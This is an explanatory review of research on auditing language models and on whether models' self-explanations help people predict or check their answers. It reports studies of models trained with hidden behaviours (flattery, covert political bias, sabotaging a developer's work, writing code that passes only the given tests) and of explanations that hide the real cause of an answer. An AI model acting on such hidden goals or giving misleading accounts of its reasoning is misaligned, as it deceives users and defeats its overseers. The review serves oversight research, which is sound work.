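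Team 4's failure suggests that access to the training data mattered a lot, although its members also came from outside Anthropic and had no access to the model's internals. The task was easier than many real audits because the training data contained documents that stated the fault outright. There would be no such documents for a fault that developed gradually from many ordinary examples.

### Do interpretability tools beat plain questioning?

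Four teams are too few to measure what each tool contributes, and people who know the answer can't repeat the search. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts to identify each model's hidden behaviour with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

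| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prewritten openings to replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three methods, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and a change to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

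The three best methods, none of which examined the model's internals, used a second model to write many different prompts and collect the answers. This gave the investigator more behaviour to look at. Without this help, it often neglected the same methods or used them badly.

Interpretability tools helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Five tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. For models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

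Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but sometimes made a large difference. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Two of the methods that used a helper model succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

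In another case, the sparse autoencoder found relevant evidence, but the investigator missed its significance. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that it is easy to check a hypothesis against the evidence but hard to come up with the right one. They saw the same problem with evidence from conversations, when the investigator mistook a model's growing enthusiasm for flattery.

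A stronger investigator might make better connections, and newer tools may make the evidence easier to understand. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On one task, where the other model was keeping a secret, the trained model was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On another, the gain was smaller, from 52% to 59%. The trained model matched or beat the best prompting-only methods on two of three tasks. But in these tests the questioner knew there was a secret and roughly what kind, which is closer to confirming a fault than to discovering one.

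*AuditBench* can't show how often these tools raise false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor identified all five correctly within two hours by reading transcripts from an automated agent, without interpretability tools. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor knew to look for sabotage, and the models had not learned to hide it, so this study also tested whether an auditor could confirm a suspected fault.

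Researchers also don't know how well results from planted faults apply to faults that arise on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which judges interpretability tools by how much they improve another model's predictions, warns that results can vary greatly with how researchers planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model. If so, interpretability tools could do worse on natural faults than they did in these audits.

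## Do language models' own explanations help people predict their answers?

In the most direct test with people, a language model's own explanations raised prediction accuracy by two percentage points. Several studies that used LLM simulators instead of people found larger gains, but stronger simulators gained less. In a 2026 study of unusual behaviour, ordinary self-explanations did not help any simulator. Self-explanations are still worth testing carefully, because anyone can get one by asking and read it without training.

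### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call chain of thought, the answer depends partly on that reasoning. A justification written after the answer can't have influenced it.

A language model's explanation of its own answer can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer. Models learn to explain themselves largely from text in which people explain their own decisions, so an explanation may describe how a person would defend the answer. *Would this change your answer?* tested this with posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. For each of two models, it examined 150 cases in which adding the user's opinion to the prompt had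 changed the model's usual verdict. When asked for its reason, the small model Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 1% of these cases, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did.

Reasoning written before the answer can leave out the real cause too. In another example from the study, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Anyone who believed the reasoning would have expected the order not to matter.

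Unfaithful explanations can still help people predict a model, so researchers also have to measure prediction directly.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, illustrate the method with a model that answers "yes" to "do dolphins swim?" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "do starfish swim?" as well. If it correctly answers "no", the explanation has still misled the reader. A reader who knew that starfish don't swim would have wrongly predicted that the model would fail on that question.

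The 2023 study used two measures. Precision is the share of correct predictions among follow-up questions that the explanation seems to settle. Generality is how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

An explanation about all aquatic animals covers more varied questions than one about dolphins' tails, but it also has more chances to be wrong.

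The models in that study, including GPT-4, gave explanations with low precision, and precision did not correlate with plausibility, or how convincing people found the explanations. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make them easier to predict. Hase and Bansal had also found no clear link between ratings and accuracy.

Limpijankit and colleagues extended the two measures to longer outputs. Nobody can predict every word of a summary, so they had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, break its explanations into separate points. Student annotators then checked how many of those points appeared in the model's output for a new input. For news summaries, 81% to 89% of the points appeared, depending on whether the model wrote the explanation before or after the summary, compared with 51% to 59% for medical suggestions.

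It is hard to tell how much the explanations of the summaries would help anyone. The researchers told the model to keep them abstract, so a typical point was that the summary should include the key event. Most readers would expect that of any news summary, and the study didn't test what people would predict without explanations. The medical result is also uncertain, because GPT-4 Turbo broke down only 57% of the medical explanations correctly.

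Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) did include a condition without explanations in *ALMANACS*, and found that explanations gave no overall benefit. They wrote yes/no questions without objectively correct answers on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring and harmful requests. GPT-4, rather than a person, made the predictions. It saw ten similar questions with the answers of the model being tested, then estimated the probability that the model would answer "yes" to a new one. In some conditions, the examples included explanations: the model's own reasons, counterfactual examples or one of two kinds of feature attribution.

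The researchers measured the error in these estimates, with zero being perfect. For one of the two models, the average error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them, and it was highest with the model's own reasons.

To check whether GPT-4 could use good explanations, Mills and colleagues also tested it on an artificial model whose workings they knew. A rough description of how that model worked cut GPT-4's prediction error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the model's exact weights cut it to 0.16. Ten people repeated part of the main test. Overall, no kind of explanation clearly helped them either, although the models' own reasons and the feature attributions seemed to help with the hiring questions. Both models that explained themselves were very small by today's standards, so the results may be weak evidence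 about newer ones.

### Predicting GPT-4's answers

Hong and Roth ran the most direct test with people. Their participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. Each saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, whether or not they thought it would be correct, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, written either before or after that answer.

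The researchers made the follow-up questions in seven ways. In three, language models wrote the questions freely. The other four involved specific kinds of change to a question, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
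| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes a premise | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" or "usually" | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose by two points. With 100 questions of each kind, that is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth gave no confidence interval for the accuracy gain, which could easily be due to chance. Everyone also did the phase without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the gain, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

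The abstract describes this more favourably, reporting that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". Among people, accuracy rose for five kinds of question, stayed the same for one and fell for one. The results section calls the improvements "modest and uneven", which is closer to the data.

One of the questions shows why an explanation may not be enough to predict the next answer. GPT-4 had answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up question was whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. GPT-4's explanation for its first answer included the different shapes and weights, which suggests that the answer would now be "yes". But it also included the objects' different purposes and the damage the game would do to the Oscars,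 which suggests "no". The explanation didn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. They did best when GPT-4's explanation included a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. Sometimes a convincing detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would describe police officers' work as dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where the detail didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

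On questions that changed a premise, people did worse than chance at predicting GPT-4's answers, with or without the explanation. Their expectations about GPT-4 must have been systematically wrong, and the explanations did little to correct them.

### Why the LLM simulators gained more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two LLM simulators. The average gain was about 30 points for the weaker, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 points for the stronger, GPT-4.1. These gains are not comparable with the two-point gain for people, who had to answer every question. The simulators could decline to guess, and the researchers counted every refusal as wrong.

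The next table shows predictions based on the reasoning GPT-4 wrote before its answers. Each figure is a rough average over the seven kinds of question, and the last column counts each skipped question as a 50/50 guess.

| LLM simulator | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions | Correct, if skipped questions were coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, without explanation | 52% | 84% | 44% | 68% |
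| Weaker, with explanation | 85% | 87% | 74% | 81% |
| Stronger, without explanation | 64% | 84% | 54% | 72% |
| Stronger, with explanation | 81% | 86% | 70% | 79% |

The explanations mainly led the simulators to guess on more questions. When the weaker simulator did guess, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 87%. Counting each skipped question as a coin toss reduces the gains from 30 and 16 points to about 13 and 7. Those gains are still larger than people's, though the simulators were also tested on a larger set of questions.

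Some of the published figures for justifications written after the answer can't be right. In one row, the weaker simulator got 35.8% of all questions correct but answered only 33.2% of them. The table above leaves out those justifications.

Even on the questions that people also answered, the simulators were poor substitutes for them. The weaker simulator made the same prediction as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, while the stronger one averaged about 57% in both conditions. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. A study with only LLM simulators therefore can't show which questions people would get wrong, and the average gain it measures from explanations may not hold for people either.

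Hong and Roth also found that explanations made the simulators less likely to predict that the model would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer had been wrong. They interpret this as explanations helping to correct the model's mistakes. But the measure only counts how often a simulator predicted the same answer again. A model that was wrong once may well give the same answer to the follow-up, and then predicting a change would be wrong.

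### A larger gain, measured without people

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases came from real records, such as those of patients, employees or bank customers. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five LLMs, rather than people, then predicted the model's answer for a similar patient whose record differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it.

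A simulator that is already right 95% of the time can't improve by ten points. The researchers therefore divided the simulatability gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from .80 to .86, the normalized gain is .06 / .20 = .30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from .50 to .56 is also six points, but the normalized gain is only .12.

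All 18 models' explanations helped on average. The normalized gains ranged from 11% to 37%, as these examples show.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

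By the same formula, the gain for people in Hong and Roth's study was about 5%.

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, greater capability made no clear difference. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest gain. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a simulator that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of 78%, compared with the actual gain of 36%.

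The normalized gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes records but 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain on moral dilemmas was −30%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

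Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five simulators to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations misled simulators more often if the person in the new case differed in education level or occupation, but not if they differed in race or sex, which people might expect a model to be evasive about. An overseer reading a single explanation would have no obvious way to tell whether it was misleading.

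### Do models know something special about themselves?

To test how much of the benefit came just from information about the task, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family of models. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%.

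The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they make decisions. If so, that knowledge accounts for only a small part of the benefit, because explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Any capable model that had seen the question and the answer could therefore have written most of what helped the simulators.

*Would this change your answer?* used a different test and found no sign that models have privileged knowledge of their own behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its behaviour, and trained a Llama model of similar size on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and swapping the models' roles gave the same result. An earlier study with the same two models had found an advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task, so whether models have such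 privileged knowledge remains an open question.

### Explaining strange behaviour

Most of the questions in these studies were ordinary, but overseers particularly need to understand behaviour that surprises them. *Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, focused on such behaviour. An AI agent read models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and looked for anything unexpected. It then edited the prompt in various ways to find the cause.

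In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, but the function gives numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" apparently caused the mistake, because the model made it in only 1 of 30 attempts when the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. LLM simulators read the conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency rose or fell by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed by 15 points or less. The simulators did the test with and without an explanation from the model that had behaved strangely, which was either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-397B.

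The two models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions of any of the five simulators, which ranged from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained both models on thousands of reports from the AI agent's investigations to teach them to name causes and describe experiments that could confirm those causes. The new explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

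The trained models gave specific, confident explanations that were often wrong. Training also made the small one cite outside influences too readily. In the test with personal disputes, it now cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, but also in 82% of cases where it hadn't. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation itself, so believing a bad explanation could lower their accuracy more than it could for weak simulators.

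Tools that examine a model's internals did not improve predictions. The researchers tested sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a newer tool that writes a description of a model's internal activity at a chosen word. When Claude Opus 4.8 saw only the conversation, it gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't in 81.4% of comparisons. With the tools, it did so in 80.8% to 81.2%. The newer tool's descriptions often mentioned both the edited detail and the strange behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered, so a simulator still had to guess which detail caused the behaviour.

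### Why the studies disagree

*Would this change your answer?* suggests that its result conflicts with that of Mayne and colleagues partly because the tasks differ. A patient's record has a short list of features, and an explanation can name the ones that matter. If a model explains that it weighed a patient's age heavily, that helps people predict its answer for a patient of a different age. A long conversation contains many more possible causes, and the explanation may not mention the one that an edit changes.

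The task can also determine which kind of explanation looks best. In their first study, Hong and Roth found almost no difference between reasoning written before an answer and justification written after it. They found a large difference in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which used questions about a passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of three small models' answers that the LLM simulator predicted exactly.

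| Explanation | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The sentence of the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential parts, described in fluent prose by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |

The reasoning helped mainly by giving information about the passage, as the test of Llama's reasoning on other models had suggested. In one example, the simulator had to predict the model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning it saw already included the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office, so the simulator correctly switched its prediction from a date to no answer.

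The last row of the table shows that a stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence helped far more than fluent prose that another model wrote from the evidence. Fluent prose can evidently leave out what a reader needs to make a prediction.

The choice of follow-up questions matters too. Mayne and colleagues criticize earlier work for using questions that depend on facts outside the explanation. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation.

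Hong and Roth's results are consistent with this criticism. People gained nothing on average from explanations when language models had written the follow-up questions freely, but gained two to six points when the questions made a specific kind of change. Choosing questions that suit the explanations has a drawback, though, because overseers can't choose which inputs a system will receive, and the inputs that cause trouble may be the ones that earlier explanations don't cover.

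The results also depend on the predictor. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the three weaker simulators gained 11 to 12 points and the two stronger ones about 5. This is only partly because the stronger ones had less room to improve, since their normalized gains were also lower, at roughly 24% compared with 33% to 36%.

The weaker simulators also often predicted that the model would change its answer when it didn't, and explanations reduced this mistake. In cases where the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B's error rate fell from 38.8% without explanations to 20.4% with them. For Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the five simulators, it fell from 17.2% to 11.8%. People who don't tend to make this mistake would gain less from the same explanations.

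Hong and Roth's study gives little support to the idea that people resemble the weaker simulators and so benefit more from explanations. Its participants started at 61%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but they gained only two points. However, they were predicting a 2023 model's answers to general knowledge questions, and nobody has yet tested people with the patient records and newer models that produced the best results for LLM simulators.

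## Do explanations help people recognise a wrong answer?

In most studies, explanations made people accept more of a model's answers, both right and wrong. Explanations helped people reject wrong answers mainly when they contained something people could check. All of these studies tested error detection, so a hit is a wrong answer that people reject and a false alarm is a correct answer that they reject.

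### Why higher accuracy can mislead

By 2020 several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in these studies the AI alone did better than people who had its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%. An explanation that persuades people to agree with a more accurate AI will raise their accuracy, even if they can't spot any of its mistakes.

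Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Each condition had about 100 people. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation consisted of highlighted words, and for the LSAT it was a short written argument.

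People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no measurable benefit. For beer reviews, human-AI team accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting its recommendation (*p* = .24). For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommendation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

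The AI's confidence was also a strong alternative to the explanations for spotting errors. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 recommendations with the lowest confidence included seven of the AI's eight errors. Someone who flagged all 25 without reading any explanation would have had a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 43%.

### Believing explanations of wrong image labels

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small studies of image classifiers, each with 50 online workers. In one task, people saw a photograph and an explanation of the classifier's label, but not the label itself, and judged whether the label was correct. The explanations came from four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produced heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree matched parts of the photograph to pieces of training photographs.

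| Explanation | Correct labels believed | Wrong labels believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People believed more than half of the wrong labels with every method. But nobody did the task without explanations, because the labels were hidden and people would have had nothing to judge. The results therefore show that people couldn't reliably use the explanations to tell right from wrong, but not that the explanations made them more trusting. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid prototype models' similarity scores and showed their prototypes separately for each class. People might have done better with the full explanations,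 although the HIVE team had simplified them because pilot participants found them overwhelming.

In another task, people saw four explanations of the same bird photograph, each for a different unnamed species, and picked the one for the correct species. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the classifier was wrong, they could still identify the species it had chosen 53.6% of the time, so the heatmaps gave them some information about the model's output, *f(x)*, but almost none about the correct answer, *y*.

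### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

A language model's explanation, unlike a heatmap, usually gives reasons why its answer is right. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested such explanations with 80 online workers, who each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be as misleading as possible. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, judged 78% of the claims correctly using passages from Wikipedia.

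The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when GPT-3.5 was right and when it was wrong. Each row is a separate group of 16 people.

| What people saw besides the claim | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's answer and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, answer and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

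People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. But every explanation came with an answer, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from the argument and how much from the answer itself. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

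| Added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

When people saw only the answer, they rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations made people less likely to reject any answer, whether wrong or correct. Sources raised the share of wrong answers people rejected by ten percentage points and lowered the share of correct answers they rejected by six, but most of the improvement on wrong answers disappeared when people also saw an explanation.

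Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not. People who opened sources may also have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which an overseer can't always count on.

Some explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions that could alert people to the error. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered "yes", then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is a share of about half. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction,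 and Kim and colleagues had not added the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

Si and colleagues also found that when people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false, then stated that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Anyone reading closely could catch this error, but a model that contradicts itself less often will produce fewer such clues.

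### Exam problems that people could not check

People sometimes already know the answer and can ignore the explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to prevent this by using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would rarely be able to solve the problem themselves.

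Each participant judged the AI's answers to eight problems, four of which it had got wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random from a larger set. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Participants were in five groups of 25:

- **Answer alone:** they saw only the problem and the AI's answer.
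- **Reasoning trace:** they also saw everything R1 wrote before answering.
- **Summary:** they saw a short version of the trace by another model.
- **One-sided justification:** they saw an argument that the answer was correct, which another model wrote afterwards.
- **Arguments for and against:** they saw reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

The main results give each group's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of correct answers that people accepted. The hit rate follows from these two numbers. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the hit rate:

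accuracy = (recall + hit rate) / 2

hit rate = 2 × accuracy − recall

For the group that saw only the answer, this gives 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7%. The last column shows the paper's own measure, "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Recall | Wrong answers caught | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
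| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

People caught the most errors with arguments for and against, and the fewest with a one-sided justification, but the differences are small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.1% comes from about six judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 14 points. A second set of figures in the paper gives slightly different hit rates, 46.0% with the trace and 45.8% with the answer alone, so there is no sign that seeing the trace made people miss more errors.

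Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy figures don't support this, because people who saw the reasoning trace did just as well. In both groups, the share of wrong answers rejected was 20.8 points higher than the share of correct answers rejected. People who saw both sides rejected answers more readily. They caught more errors but also rejected 32% of correct answers, compared with 24% for people who saw the trace. An overseer who considers missing an error worse than rejecting a correct answer would prefer to see both sides.

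Another claim in the paper's introduction is that reasoning traces and justifications increased false trust. But by the paper's own measure, the group that saw only the answer did worst, a point acknowledged in a footnote. This measure can mislead. For example, the one-sided justification led people to accept more wrong answers but also many more correct ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong.

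Knowing the subject helped more than any explanation. When participants said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, they were 80.0% accurate with the AI's answer alone. When they said they couldn't solve it, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided justification and between 56.7% and 58.9% with the other three kinds of explanation.

People also relied heavily on whether the reasoning made sense to them. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and 35.6% when they said it had not. The reported figures imply that the AI was wrong in about 45% of cases where the trace had helped and 56% of cases where it had not. A confusing trace was therefore a much weaker sign of error than people assumed.

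### Does it help to see both sides?

Si and colleagues found a clearer benefit from arguments on both sides, but also a clear cost. Compared with GPT-3.5's answer and explanation, the two arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when GPT-3.5 was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. Which works better overall depends on how often the model is right. If *a* is the model's accuracy, the two are equal when

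0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) = 0.73*a* + 0.56(1 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 0.60. Below 60%, people would do better with both sides. Above it, as with GPT-3.5's 78%, they would do better with a single explanation, unless missed errors cost much more than false alarms.

An accuracy of 56% is also close to guessing. Seeing both sides seems to have stopped people from following wrong answers, but not to have helped them much to see what was true. They mostly went by which argument was more convincing, and a language model can argue well for a false claim. Some people believed the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, even though they had read a correct argument that he ranks fifth. The argument for the claim simply repeated that he was third.

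GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to defend its assigned side, so both arguments reached the same conclusion. This was a useful clue, and people based their decision on it in about a quarter of cases. As with contradictions, they would lose this clue if the model were better at arguing.

The arguments against an answer may also be too general to help. Palod and colleagues give an example in which the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer was a list of mistakes someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong, with no claim that the solution contained any of them. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether it does.

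### A case where explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped much more with one kind of task than another. They first tested 27 students on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw an explanation.

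A second study with 100 students measured error recovery: rejecting a wrong answer and choosing the right one. This is harder than noticing an error. Students recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw a language model's explanation, and from 37.5% when they saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (*p* = .055).

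The third study used LSAT questions and had 80 students in four groups. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on six of the ten questions.

| Added to the AI's answer | Correct answers followed | Errors recovered from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

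With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students followed more of its correct answers and recovered from more of its errors. This is the clearest exception to the general pattern. Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit a task in words because the reader can compare the argument with the question. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes.

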